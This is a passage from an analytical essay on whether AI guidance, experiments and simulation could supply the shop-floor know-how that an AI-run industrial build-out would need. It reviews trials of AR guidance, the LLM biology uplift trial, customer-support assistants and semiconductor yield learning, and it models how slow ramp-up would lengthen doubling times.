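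Results also differ on what improves. *Design and Implementation of the Transparent, Interpretable, and Multimodal (TIM)* (2025) reports that most earlier studies found fewer errors, while some found that people worked faster and others that they worked more slowly. In *Multi-Camera AR Guidance System for Surgical Instrument Handling and Assembly* (2026), participants in a simulated operation assembled instruments faster with the guidance than with a paper manual, but their error rates did not differ significantly. They rated the mental demand of using the guidance at 43 out of 100, compared with 76 for the manual.

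In that trial, the guidance helped people who had used the instruments fewer than four times, and the advantage disappeared between four and six uses. On a line where each worker repeats a task every minute, six repetitions take six minutes. Constant guidance would help much after the first day only if the task were much harder than assembling those instruments. Guidance seems more promising for installing and repairing machines, since a technician may do a particular job only a few times a year.

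Some reported gains also cover only part of a job. In one 16-person study from the smart-glasses survey, a system that followed the user's gaze cut the time spent selecting parts from 47.5 to 39.0 seconds, or 18%. The study did not establish a gain in total assembly time. If selecting parts took a quarter of that time, the 18% cut would shorten the whole job by only about 4.5%.

### Beginners in a cleanroom

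Lin and colleagues tested APEX on work much closer to chipmaking, comparing beginners who used it with beginners who had only the operating manual. In plasma etching, those with the manual often failed to complete the steps, while those with APEX were as productive as a typical experienced user. In spin-coating, which spreads a liquid into a thin film by spinning the wafer, the APEX users got the thickness within the target range on their first attempt. The others produced a broken film or one of the wrong thickness.

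A manual alone is a weak comparison, though, and a fairer test would also have included beginners taught by a person or by a video of an expert. Five of the thirteen authors work for UltraReality Technology, which appears to supply the goggle software, so an independent trial would be more convincing. The tasks were also short, and nobody measured how beginners performed over months of production.

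APEX also relied on people who already had the skill. Lin and colleagues filmed experts carrying out each procedure, sometimes recorded their hand and eye movements, and matched the recordings to the written steps. Someone copying an existing industry could do the same if they were able to film its workers, but a new industry would have no experts to film. Lin and colleagues did use APEX to develop a new process for making soft brain probes, and it suggested another method when a thin layer proved hard to transfer. But its users were researchers, so this does not show that an AI could help beginners do the same.

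The developers of LabOS, a similar system, claim equally good results. One of them, Cong, says in Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts* that after one week of training with it, junior scientists got results in a cell experiment that he could not distinguish from an expert's. He was judging his own product, and the article does not describe a controlled trial.

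### A randomized trial in a biology laboratory

In the closest randomized test of AI help for beginners in physical work, participants had language models but no goggles. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either language models and the internet (77 people) or the internet only (76 people). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory, without a teacher or a written procedure. They could make as many attempts as they liked at five tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

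Of the 77 people with language models, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). If two more people in the language-model group had succeeded, its success rate would have been the higher one. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with language models and 19% without. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so its main result is weak evidence about whether language models help.

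After the trial, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks and estimated that people were 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task with language models, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than not, but language models might also have made people slightly less likely to succeed, and a threefold improvement is unlikely. The language-model group also got further through the procedures. For 21 of the 22 stages tracked, more people in that group than in the other completed the stage.

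Experts had expected growing cells to be hard, because it requires sterile handling and an eye for whether cells are healthy, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. Yet 55% of the internet group succeeded without a mentor or a language model, compared with 69% of the group that had a language model. This counts against the premise that people can learn such skills only from somebody who has them, although the participants did have weeks of practice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may convey this kind of skill better than text does.

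The trial tested a weaker form of guidance than the one proposed for AI-directed labour, because participants had to realize that they needed help, describe the problem and judge the answer. Forty per cent of those with language models never uploaded a picture for analysis. An AI watching through a camera could have interrupted participants who did not know they were making a mistake.

Poor advice was also part of the problem. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined one task using the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the language models. The task began with a choice that people could make entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the language-model group as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them finished, so manual skill looked like the main obstacle. But the notebooks showed that only 29 had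 started the hands-on stage with a workable plan, so the success rate at that stage was up to 41% (12 of 29), not 21% (12 of 56).

The 29 may have been more capable than the rest, who might not have done as well even with the right plan. But the reanalysis shows that some failures people might have blamed on missing tacit knowledge were failures of reasoning. Rodriguez and colleagues report that language models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. A purely cognitive AI presumably would not make these mistakes either.

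Nobody appears to have published a randomized repeat with 2026 models. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends running such trials every six months and cautions that nobody yet knows whether these trials overstate or understate AI's effect in real use.

Industry has seen little benefit from AI at the laboratory bench so far. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* describes a spring 2026 survey of 300 industry leaders, in which 54% saw AI delivering value in regulatory paperwork and 1% in laboratories that handle chemicals or living material. The published answers add up to less than 100%, so respondents may have had to choose one area. If so, the 1% would understate how many found some use for AI at the bench. Still, Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports a similar finding by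 Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that researchers use AI a great deal, but it helps them less in the laboratory.

### What happened in customer support

The evidence from office work is stronger. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents as their company gradually introduced an AI assistant. The assistant read each chat and suggested replies, which the agent could use, edit or ignore. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour on average.

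The less skilled agents gained the most, about 30%. With the assistant, agents with two months' experience did as well as unassisted agents with more than six months'. The best agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little. The weaker agents also began to write more like the strong ones, which suggests that the assistant had learned the best agents' habits and was passing them on.

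The agents seem to have learned from the assistant's suggestions as well as copying them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that when the software failed, agents were still more productive than they had been before they had the assistant. The effect was largest among those who had followed its advice most closely.

Later field experiments suggest that the benefit depends on how a company uses the AI. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) studied customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, where an assistant shortened chats and raised customers' ratings. But customers were just as likely to come back within three days, so the agents were probably not solving more of the underlying problems, and the best agents found the assistant disruptive. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a telemarketing company where an AI dealt with customers first and passed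 on only the interested ones. The less skilled sales staff then became slower, because only difficult conversations were left. The review concludes that AI help during a task benefits beginners, while dividing the work between AI and people benefits experts.

These results transfer only partly to factories. An AI can do part of a support agent's job by writing a sentence for the agent to send, but a fitter told to "press a little harder" still has to do the pressing. The AI can also read everything the customer and the agent write, while a factory camera misses whatever is hidden, hot or inside a machine. Chats also leave a complete record of what the best agents did and whether it worked, which few factories have for manual skills. The office evidence is therefore most useful for tasks such as diagnosing a fault from its symptoms, where the worker mainly lacks information he could be told.

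### Who would train the next experts?

If guidance cannot convey all of a skill, beginners will still need time with an expert. In Ide's model, novices become as skilled as the expert they work for, and automation could move some of them to a less skilled expert. Suppose the best expert in a trade has a skill of 100 and employs six novices. A machine then takes over half of the novices' tasks, so she needs only three. The other three are hired by an expert with a skill of 60, who previously could not get staff at a wage he could afford. All six novices still have jobs, and output rises because both experts are now producing, but the average skill of the next generation is 80 instead of 100.

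The novices would pay to stay with the best expert, but they have no savings, and no bank will lend against a skill it cannot repossess. They can offer her only their labour, which the machine has made less valuable. However, more novices could learn from her if automation saved her enough supervision to expand. If she could run three production lines with three novices on each, she would train nine people instead of six. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the loss of places with the best experts better than this expansion, but acknowledges that there is little direct evidence on how technology changes who learns from whom.

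In the model, the damage appears only in the next generation, so the effect would matter little to an AI that finished its build-out before the current experts retired. It would matter more over several decades, or in a trade whose few remaining experts were already old. An AI that managed a whole industry could also pay the best experts to keep more novices than they needed, because it would benefit from those novices' skill later.

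Good guidance would weaken the model's central assumption by letting novices learn from an expert they had never met, as some of the support agents apparently did. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the best agents increasingly followed the AI's suggestions, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their work. If the best workers stop finding their own solutions, later versions of the AI will have fewer good examples to learn from when a new problem appears.

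## Could experiments and simulation replace shop-floor experience?

When a problem is new, no expert knows its cause, so somebody has to find it by experiment. An AI could try to get other missing know-how the same way. For example, it could try different amounts of gas in an etching machine and measure the results, instead of hiring people who already know how much the machine needs.

Some factories already learn mostly through experiments. Bohn and Lapré's *Accelerated Learning by Experimentation* describes four production lines at Bekaert, a maker of steel wire. Bekaert ran one line as a learning laboratory, where the number of improvement projects, each a series of experiments, explained the gains in productivity. The other three lines were meant to learn the same way, but they struggled and improved through ordinary production experience instead. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing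 in Semiconductor Manufacturing* finds that learning curves in chip plants also come from deliberate work on yield rather than as a by-product of volume. It adds that some of this knowledge applies only where engineers developed the process, so a new site would have to repeat part of the work.

### Finding an unknown cause

An engineer who doesn't know why yield is low starts by listing the variables that might matter, then varies them, measures what happens and uses the result to choose the next test. In a typical series of experiments described by Bohn and Lapré, the engineer first finds where in the process the fault arises, then tests ideas about the mechanism, then tries remedies and looks for side effects, and finally searches for the best settings.

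Twenty variables with two settings each give about a million combinations, as with the differences between Intel's factories. Changing one variable at a time takes only 21 runs, but it misses interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on the setting of another. Twenty variables form 190 pairs that might interact.

Engineers therefore often begin with a screening design, which changes many variables at once in a balanced pattern. A standard design handles 20 variables in 24 runs. Each variable is set high in 12 runs and low in the other 12, so comparing the average results of the two groups gives the variable's own effect, called its main effect. The main effects of the other variables cancel out.

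Interactions do not cancel out, and they can look like main effects. A smaller design with invented yields shows how.

| Run | Temperature | Pressure | Gas flow | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | low | low | high | 80% |
| 2 | high | low | low | 60% |
| 3 | low | high | low | 60% |
| 4 | high | high | high | 80% |

More gas seems to raise the yield by 20 points. But the yield is also high whenever temperature and pressure match, so the gas may have no effect. Four more runs with the gas settings reversed would show which explanation is right. In the 24-run design, each interaction distorts several main effects a little, which is harder to notice.

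An experiment can test only the variables its designer thought to include. In *Noise and Learning in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Bohn (1995) estimated that a chip process had about 1,000 control variables and a similar number of environmental ones, which together form about two million pairs. Experience helps an engineer pick the 20 variables worth testing, but even Intel's engineers did not think of the length of a hose. An AI could list many more variables, but testing them would take more experimental runs.

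### Noise

Wafers that receive the same treatment still have different yields, and this noise can hide a real improvement. To compare two recipes, an engineer needs roughly this many wafers in each group:

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of yield among wafers treated alike, and δ is the change the experiment is meant to detect. The 1.96 is for 95% confidence, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real. With a standard deviation of 5 points, detecting a 1-point change takes about 390 wafers per group. Halving the standard deviation cuts that to about 98.

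A screening design could test all 20 variables with the same 780 wafers, whereas 20 separate experiments would use 15,600. But at 95% confidence, about one in 20 harmless variables will look important by chance, so the engineer has to confirm the results.

Bohn measured the noise in five chip plants. In the usual experiment, engineers split a batch of 25 wafers, gave about half a new recipe at one step and treated them all alike afterwards. Bohn used wafer-by-wafer yields from normal production to simulate thousands of such experiments. He assumed that engineers would adopt whichever recipe had the higher yield, so an experiment that gave no information would miss a real improvement half the time.

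An experiment of this kind missed a real 3% improvement 18.5% of the time in the plant with the least random variation and 40.5% of the time in the plant with the most. Most improvements after a process's first year were between 0.5% and 3%, and one percentage point of yield on a single product could be worth $250,000 to $2.5 million a year.

Using more wafers helps, but the number needed soon becomes impractical. Bohn calculated that, to have a 90% chance of detecting a 1% improvement, one of the quieter plants needed 50 batches and the noisiest needed 630. At 20 batches a week, 630 batches would take more than seven months of production.

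Much of the noise came from the way people ran the plants. Bohn lists operators' adjustments, maintenance, contamination and processing errors among the causes. One of his informants thought that up to a third of experimental batches were processed incorrectly at some step. If a third were, only about 13% of planned five-experiment series would be free of such errors. Two of the plants made the same product by the same process, yet one had half the noise of the other at a similar or earlier stage. A well-run shop floor therefore learns faster from experiments. An AI could help by enforcing consistent work, but it would depend on people or machines to do that work.

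Bohn's figures are more than thirty years old, and four of the five plants belonged to one company. Modern fabs are more automated and may well have less process noise. But Bohn left out several batches that looked abnormal, and an engineer at one plant had chosen its better batches for him, so the plants probably had more process noise than his data indicate.

### Waiting for wafers

Suppose a batch of wafers takes ten weeks to go through a fab. Five successive rounds of experiments then take 50 weeks. If human engineers need another week per round to analyse the results and plan the next step, the total is 55 weeks. An AI that did the analysis and planning instantly would save only 9% of the time.

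It could save much more by needing fewer rounds. Suppose yield has fallen after a plant made 20 changes, and one of them is to blame. The engineers could undo ten changes, see whether the fault disappears, and keep halving the list, which takes up to five rounds. Or they could run five batches at once, each with a different selection of changes undone. Five batches can give 32 patterns of good and bad results, enough for each change to have its own, so the engineers would have an answer in ten weeks.

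This shortcut can fail when two of the changes cause the fault only in combination. Undoing either one then removes the fault, and the pattern may point to a third change that had nothing to do with it. Human engineers could use the same shortcut, but Bohn saw little use of statistical methods when he visited plants in several companies, whereas an AI would at least use them every time.

Fabs can also speed up experiments by moving their batches to the front of every queue. Bohn and Lapré report that this roughly halves the wait but slows normal production, and that a cycle still generally takes more than a month. One fab may have 50 experiments in progress at a time. An AI with enough money could reserve a whole fab for experiments. Chip-makers already do something like this when they debug a new process, then cut the share of experiments to perhaps 5% once production is under way. Extra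 capacity allows more experiments per round but doesn't shorten the rounds.

Measuring early saves the most time. In an example from Bohn and Lapré, engineers suspect a fault in layer 10 of a 30-layer chip. If they wait for finished chips, the result takes 42 days, plus a few for setup and testing. Measuring a small test structure right after layer 10 gives them a result within a few days, without noise from the 20 later layers. But they need to know what to measure and be confident that no later step will interact with a change to layer 10.

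An AI's reasoning could help find a good early measurement. In the 1990s, medical researchers suspected that the amount of HIV in a patient's blood predicted how the disease would develop. They tested blood that laboratories had stored ten years earlier from 1,600 patients whose outcomes were already known, so they didn't have to wait years for an answer. Over 99% of those with very low levels had survived six years, compared with 30% of those with very high levels. A fab that kept samples from old batches could check a new measurement in the same way.

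Early measurements can also mislead. The diabetes drug Avandia was meant to control blood sugar, the usual measure of whether a diabetes treatment is working. But it raised the odds of death from cardiovascular causes by 64%, according to one estimate that Bohn and Lapré cite.

Ageing tests are another kind of waiting that good planning cannot remove. Engineers run chips hot to make them wear out sooner. A standard formula for the speed-up is

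speed-up = exp[(E/k) × (1/T(use) − 1/T(test))]

E measures how strongly heat affects the failure, k is Boltzmann's constant and the temperatures are in kelvin. For a typical E of 0.7 electronvolts, a chip at 125°C ages about 78 times as fast as one at 55°C, so six weeks of testing are equivalent to nearly nine years of use. A hotter test would be quicker but might cause failures that never happen in normal use. Such tests also miss some problems, as TSMC found with its spun-on insulator.

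### Engineers against algorithms

*Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023), from the equipment maker Lam Research, used a contest to estimate the monetary value of an engineer's experience. People and algorithms competed to develop a recipe for plasma etching, which uses an electrically charged gas to cut patterns into a wafer. The recipe had to etch a deep, narrow hole of a given shape in a film of silicon dioxide. A simulator calculated the result of each recipe. Each recipe cost a notional $1,000 to test, each batch cost another $1,000, and whoever hit the target at the lowest total cost won. A random recipe had a 0.003% chance of success.

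The algorithms used Bayesian optimization. This method fits a statistical model to the results so far, which predicts the outcome of an untried recipe x and also how uncertain that prediction is. One common rule is to try the recipe with the highest score

score(x) = μ(x) + κ × s(x)

where μ is the predicted quality, s is the uncertainty and κ sets how adventurous the search is. If recipe A should score 80, give or take 1, and recipe B should score 78, give or take 5, then with κ = 1 the algorithm tries B, because B might turn out much better.

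The best of six professional engineers reached the target for $105,000. Kanarik and colleagues ran three algorithms 100 times each, and only 13 of the 300 attempts reached it for less. One unsuccessful attempt that they let continue cost $739,000. The algorithms wasted their early trials on recipes that had no chance of working. The engineers made quick progress at first but then struggled to get every measurement right at once.

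The cheapest approach was for the engineer to start and an algorithm to finish. With the best algorithm and the best-timed handover, the median cost was $52,000. The cost was higher if the engineer handed over too early, because the algorithm had too little guidance, or too late, because the engineer was slow at fine-tuning.

The contest is old but still useful for judging the value of experience. All six engineers had doctorates in the physical sciences, but the three seniors had more than seven years' experience and the three juniors had less than one. The seniors spent about half as much as the juniors to make the same progress. The juniors are a reasonable stand-in for a purely cognitive AI because they knew the theory but had little practice. However, the contest involved only six people and one simulated step, and nobody had to handle a machine.

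The algorithms, by contrast, began with no knowledge of theory or practice. The engineer helped them partly by narrowing the range for each setting, which alone raised a random recipe's chance of success about ninetyfold, to 0.27%. A list of ranges is codified knowledge, and an AI that had read the literature on etching might have produced a fairly good one without visiting a fab.

The contest also compared costs without accounting for time. At an average of four recipes per batch, the winning engineer's $105,000 would have paid for about 84 recipes in 21 batches. The algorithms tested one recipe per batch after their random start, so a cheaper search could easily have taken longer.

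Kanarik and colleagues used a simulator partly because differences between real wafers, machines and measuring instruments would have made the results hard to interpret. The simulator removed the noise that Bohn had found to be a serious obstacle, so it remained unclear whether an algorithm could do as well with real material.

### Real machines since 2023

An algorithm has since succeeded on its own with real wafers, at least for one step. In *Automated Discovery of Laser Dicing Processes with Bayesian Optimization for Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2025), Leeftink, Doll and colleagues applied Bayesian optimization to an industrial machine that cuts wafers into chips with a laser. Adapting the cut to a new kind of wafer often takes an expert two to four weeks. The algorithm had to choose 11 settings for three passes of the laser, balance six goals such as speed and strength, and avoid faults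 such as cracks.

In the first stage, a technician ran each proposed cut and inspected it under a microscope. The team saved time by delaying strength tests, which break ten or more chips for each side of the chip tested, until the search had narrowed. On complex production wafers, the algorithm's process produced chips as strong as the expert's and was 34% faster. It also contradicted some common beliefs among engineers about what works.

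The technicians did not need to know how to tune the cut, but experts still decided how much weight each goal should have and supplied the machine's physical limits. When an expert refined the finished process, it became faster still without losing strength. Four of the seven authors work for ASMPT, which makes the machine, so a trial by an ASMPT customer would be more convincing. The task also suited an algorithm because a microscope showed the quality of each cut without the need to wait for later steps.

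Self-driving laboratories, in which an algorithm chooses the experiments and automated equipment carries them out, can also produce codified knowledge that people can use. *Interpretable self-driving sputtering epitaxy reveals human-usable growth rules for β-Ga2O3 films* describes a laboratory that learned to grow thin films of gallium oxide by adjusting the temperature, the power and the flows of two gases. The researchers extracted a growth rule from its results. A person then followed a strategy based on the rule, adjusting one setting at a time without an algorithm, and nearly matched the laboratory's best film after 58 runs. However, four settings are few enough to adjust one by one, so a person without the rule might also have done fairly well.

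Other striking claims rest on simulation. *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond* (Gu, Ying and colleagues, 2025) reports a method that found an etching recipe in five iterations, compared with at least 20 for Lam's combined approach and 84 for a senior engineer. But the 20 and the 84 come from Lam's contest, while the five comes from a test on synthetic data, so the three results are not from the same task.

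The method also requires data on how the machine's output would respond to a small change in each setting. A simulator can calculate this, but on a real etching machine an engineer would have to measure it. With 11 settings, that could mean 11 extra trials per iteration, or about 60 in all.

Language models can now choose recipes too. *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models on ALD process* (2026) tests them on tuning a simulated reactor for atomic layer deposition, which builds up extremely thin films. *VPEvolve* (2026) concerns recipes for computational lithography, the calculations behind printing a chip's pattern, and compares agents that keep notes on earlier trials with agents that do not. These models have the background knowledge that Lam's algorithms lacked. But a simulated reactor has no worn parts or mislabelled batches, so these tests provide more evidence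 about planning than about running a plant.

No outside laboratory appears to have repeated any of these results. Repeating the laser cutter and gallium oxide film experiments elsewhere would also show how much of what the algorithm learned applied only to one machine.

### When is a simulation good enough?

A simulation can replace a physical trial when its errors are smaller than the tolerance the product allows. This is often the case when engineers know the governing equations and can measure the inputs. Bohn and Lapré say that computer models that divide an object into many small elements have revolutionized experiments in several branches of engineering. Physical substitutes can also work. A steel company found that water flowed much like molten steel, so it tested new equipment with scale models and water.

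Plasma etching is harder to simulate because the result depends on many interactions between the gas, the wafer and the parts of the machine. *EPreNet* describes an early neural network that predicted etching bias, the difference between the intended pattern and the etched one, with an average error below 15%. For a bias of 20 nanometres, a 15% error is 3 nanometres. That would matter little for the hole in Gu and colleagues' task, whose width could vary by 10 nanometres either way, but a designer who needed accuracy to one nanometre would still have to etch real wafers. Leeftink and colleagues report that accurate simulators do not exist for laser cutting.

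Even a poor simulator can reduce the number of real trials. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 candidate recipes are good, and that a simulator passes 80% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. That leaves 107 recipes, eight of them good. An engineer testing recipes at random would need about 91 trials on average to find a good one from the original list, but only 12 from the shorter list. *Analytics-statistics mixed training and its fitness to semisupervised manufacturing* similarly found that, for etching, adding results from a simple, only partly correct physical model to a neural network's training data made its predictions significantly more accurate.

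Simulators are least reliable when the cause of a problem is unknown, because they include only the effects their programmers thought to put in. A simulated etching machine would not have revealed Intel's hose problem unless its programmers had already suspected the hose. Real experiments done away from the production line can have the same weakness. When Bekaert's factories used results from the company's central research laboratory, their learning slowed on average, because the small laboratory equipment differed too much from a full-scale line.

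An AI could improve its simulator as data came in from the plant. Kanarik and colleagues expect engineers to keep needing new data close to the target, where small interactions between settings matter most. A company copying an existing process might buy that data along with the recipe. For a new process, the data would have to come from the first real wafers, only as fast as the line could produce them.

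## How much would missing know-how slow an AI-run industrial build-out?

Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that an economy in which AI and robots did all the work could double its physical output roughly every year. At that pace, half of all factories would be less than a year old. New plants usually perform poorly at first. This hardly affects total output today because most plants are old, but it could reduce output a great deal in an economy growing that fast.

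### A tenfold gain from directing people

Forethought expects AI to raise output first by guiding human workers. It estimates a tenfold increase by multiplying three gains: workers become about twice as productive, organizations become about three times as productive, and the number of manual workers doubles as AI takes over office jobs. The product is 12, which Forethought rounds to about 10.

The first gain is based on studies in which the very best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. An AI would have to bring everyone up to that level mainly by giving advice. The AI assistant for customer-support agents raised the productivity of even the less skilled agents by only about 30%, though it could write some of the answers itself.

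For the second gain, Forethought assumes that AI could make the average firm as productive as a firm two standard deviations above the mean. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the series of posts behind Binder's article, gives a much more cautious estimate of about 12%. Plants at the 90th percentile of their industry get roughly 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant, but Binder attributes only about a third of the spread between plants to things an AI could improve, such as management.

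With a 30% gain from workers, 12% from management and the same doubling of the workforce, output would rise to 2.9 times its current level (1.3 × 1.12 × 2). Even this assumes that former office workers would soon produce as much as experienced manual workers do now. They would also need machines, though many plants could run extra shifts. A threefold gain therefore seems easier to defend than a tenfold one, unless the AI found better ways of working than the best firms use today.

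### Robots and factories that copy themselves

Forethought expects robots to replace human workers next, and estimates in two ways how fast their number could double. One compares what American manufacturers produce in a year with the capital they use. In 2022 they added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of capital, so they would need about two years to produce as much capital as they already had. If they continuously reinvested everything, and nothing wore out, their capital would double in about 1.4 years:

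doubling time = ln 2 / (2.6 / 5.4) ≈ 1.4 years

The note gives both figures in billions, evidently by mistake, since government data put all private buildings and equipment in the United States at about $27 trillion, according to the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. The note's formula for the doubling time is also upside down, but the worked examples are correct. Forethought then supposes that superhuman management could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, and settles on roughly a year or less.

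The other estimate is of how soon a robot would pay for itself. A $100,000 robot that worked day and night could do about $240,000 of work a year, so it would earn back its cost in five months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also estimates less than six months, and Binder, who assumes a $30,000 robot, gets six weeks. These figures value the robot's work at the wage of someone who can already do the job. If the $100,000 robot did only 30% as much work in its first year, it would take about 13 months to pay for itself instead of five.

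Doubling also takes longer than payback, because more robots need more factories. Forethought therefore lengthens its estimate to between one and two years, then shortens it again by assuming that AI would do the engineering cheaply.

Binder's own forecast is more detailed. He assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the cognitive work people do at a competitive cost, and argues that it could also control robots. He then uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and companion tables of the equipment each one holds. The calculation looks for the mix of industries that grows fastest when nobody consumes anything:

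x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists each industry's output. For each unit of output, A gives the materials and services an industry uses up, D gives the replacements for worn-out equipment, and B gives the stock of buildings and machines it needs. The remaining output goes into new capacity, which grows at the rate g.

Suppose, for example, that an economy's only product is machines, and that it has a stock of 80 and makes 100 a year. It uses up 40 of the new machines as materials and needs 10 to replace worn-out ones. The remaining 50 enlarge the stock by 62.5% a year, so output doubles in about 1.1 years. The real tables give much the same answer. The table below converts the results in the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* into doubling times, with each row adding a cost to the row above.

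| Cost added | Plants run as they do now | Plants run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| None (labour is free) | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computers | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Harder mining, replacing fossil fuels | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Construction lags | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Consumption | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

The lags in this table average one month for equipment and six months for buildings. In Binder's results, with plants running day and night, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would lengthen the doubling time from 0.9 to 1.5 years, not counting the costs further down the table. This suggests that the increase would slow growth significantly, although his article says it would not.

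Today's economy would also take time to reach this pace, because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machines. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* measures progress by energy output, since every industry needs energy and the supply is slow to expand. With construction lags and plausible rates of saving, energy output would take four to five years to double for the first time. If half of output went into investment and new capital took six months to come into use, the next doubling would take 2.3 years.

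Both forecasts give a doubling time of about a year, but they are not independent. Forethought credits Binder and a colleague with suggesting the comparison between output and capital.

### Where know-how enters the calculation

The tables mostly describe plants with experienced staff, settled processes and mature yields. In an industry that adds 3% to its plants each year and replaces another 3%, only about 6% of plants are less than a year old. Binder applies the same figures to an economy in which half the plants are new.

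A drop in yield reduces growth by a larger proportion than it reduces output. Suppose the one-product economy still processes enough material for 100 machines, but a fifth of them come out as scrap. It still uses 40 machines as materials and 10 as replacements, which leaves 30 of the 80 good ones for expansion instead of 50. The doubling time rises from 1.1 to 1.8 years. If half came out as scrap, none would be left for expansion and growth would stop.

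This example exaggerates the danger because it gives every industry the same poor yield. Intel survived the 1970s with a combined yield of about 14%. An economy can tolerate such a low yield in one industry if that industry's product is a small share of what other industries need. Manufacturers can also melt down and reuse some kinds of scrap.

The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* accounts for some of the ramp-up by giving 19 industries, including chipmaking, metals and chemicals, an extra delay for commissioning new plants. Binder assumes that AI would cut this delay to about a third. He also lists "fab yield curves", along with the hardening of concrete, among the physical limits on how far AI could shorten such times. A yield curve partly reflects how quickly people find out what is wrong, so it is uncertain how much AI could shorten it. The section on experiments suggests that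 fewer rounds of tests would help more than faster thinking between rounds.

The same part of the series estimates that changes in production methods could cut the doubling time to between four and eight months. One change is to choose the cheapest method for each product from tables for 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. Older plants used more labour and less machinery, which would suit an economy with cheap robots. Binder imagines a 1947 steel mill with 50 workers, where a 2017 mill would have five.

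An old table shows how much coal and labour the 1947 mill used, but not what its 50 workers knew. Most of them have died, and much of their work must have depended on skills that later machines made unnecessary. An AI that went back to such methods would almost be starting a new industry. For judging how fast an AI could copy existing plants, the estimate of four to eight months is therefore much less reliable than the estimate of about a year.

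*The AI Industrial Explosion* concedes in its second part that early construction may be slower while Binder's automated builders learn the techniques. A lack of data could prolong that learning. *Factories Learn and Forget* argues that factories have produced training data for decades but have not captured it systematically, so AI models for manufacturing remain weak. An AI that ran its own plants could at least record this data from the first day.

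### Can freed workers do the last tasks?

Binder argues that even if some tasks resist automation for years, this would matter less than it seems, because workers freed from every other task could do them. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. He expects that by then somebody would probably have worked out how to automate the rest.

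The arithmetic is right if an accountant or a driver can quickly learn the remaining work. But the last tasks to be automated may well be the ones whose skills are hardest to pass on. A likely example is repairing and maintaining the equipment in chip fabs. In the post *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, somebody who works on chip yields expects AI to speed up the work of process and yield engineers 100 to 1,000 times, but says that fabs are short of technicians who can do this work on the equipment. The post also lists training those technicians among the things AI could accelerate.

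The training formula in the first section shows how fast they would have to learn. If plants doubled every year, a 20-fold increase would take about 4.3 years. If each skilled worker trains two novices at a time and training takes one year, the skilled workforce grows 20-fold in 2.7 years, so it would not hold the plants back. If training takes seven years, the same increase takes 19 years. To keep up with the plants, training has to take less than about 19 months with two novices per skilled worker, but can take nearly three and a half years with ten.

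Binder's reply therefore works for skills that people can learn in weeks or months. These seem to include some laboratory skills, since most novices in the biology trial learned to grow cells within eight weeks. The reply does not work for skills that take as long to learn as paper-making did at Frogmore, unless AI can greatly shorten the training or robots can do the work.

In Jones and Tonetti's model of bottleneck tasks, every task is essential, so total output stays finite even with an infinite amount of some tasks. A fab with unlimited etching machines, for example, would still make no chips if nobody could keep its vacuum pumps running. Binder accepts this limit but expects automation to remove it eventually. Even if it never did, output could grow 20-fold in his example, or 100-fold if people had to do only one task in 100.

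### How much would a slow ramp cost?

An invented model gives a rough idea of the slowdown. Suppose the economy consists of identical plants that build more plants, and each new plant produces only a fraction y of a mature plant's net output for its first L years, then the full amount. If every plant worked fully from the start, the number of plants would grow at a rate b.

When the number of plants grows at a steady rate r, the share of plants older than L years is e^(−rL). The average contribution per plant is therefore y + (1 − y)e^(−rL), and the growth rate solves

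r = b × [y + (1 − y) × e^(−rL)]

The rate r appears on both sides because more of the plants are young when growth is faster. When y is zero, the equation is the same as the one for construction lags in the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*.

If output would double every year without any delay, b is 0.69, and the doubling times are as follows.

| Net output of a new plant | L = 6 months | L = 1 year | L = 3 years | L = 5 years |
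|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of a mature plant's | 1.1 years | 1.2 years | 1.3 years | 1.4 years |
| 30% of a mature plant's | 1.2 years | 1.4 years | 1.9 years | 2.2 years |
| Nothing | 1.3 years | 1.6 years | 2.4 years | 3.1 years |

Net output is what is left after a plant has used its materials and replaced its worn-out equipment. In the economy with one product, if a plant made 65% as many good machines as a mature plant, it would contribute 30% as much to growth, and at 50% it would contribute nothing.

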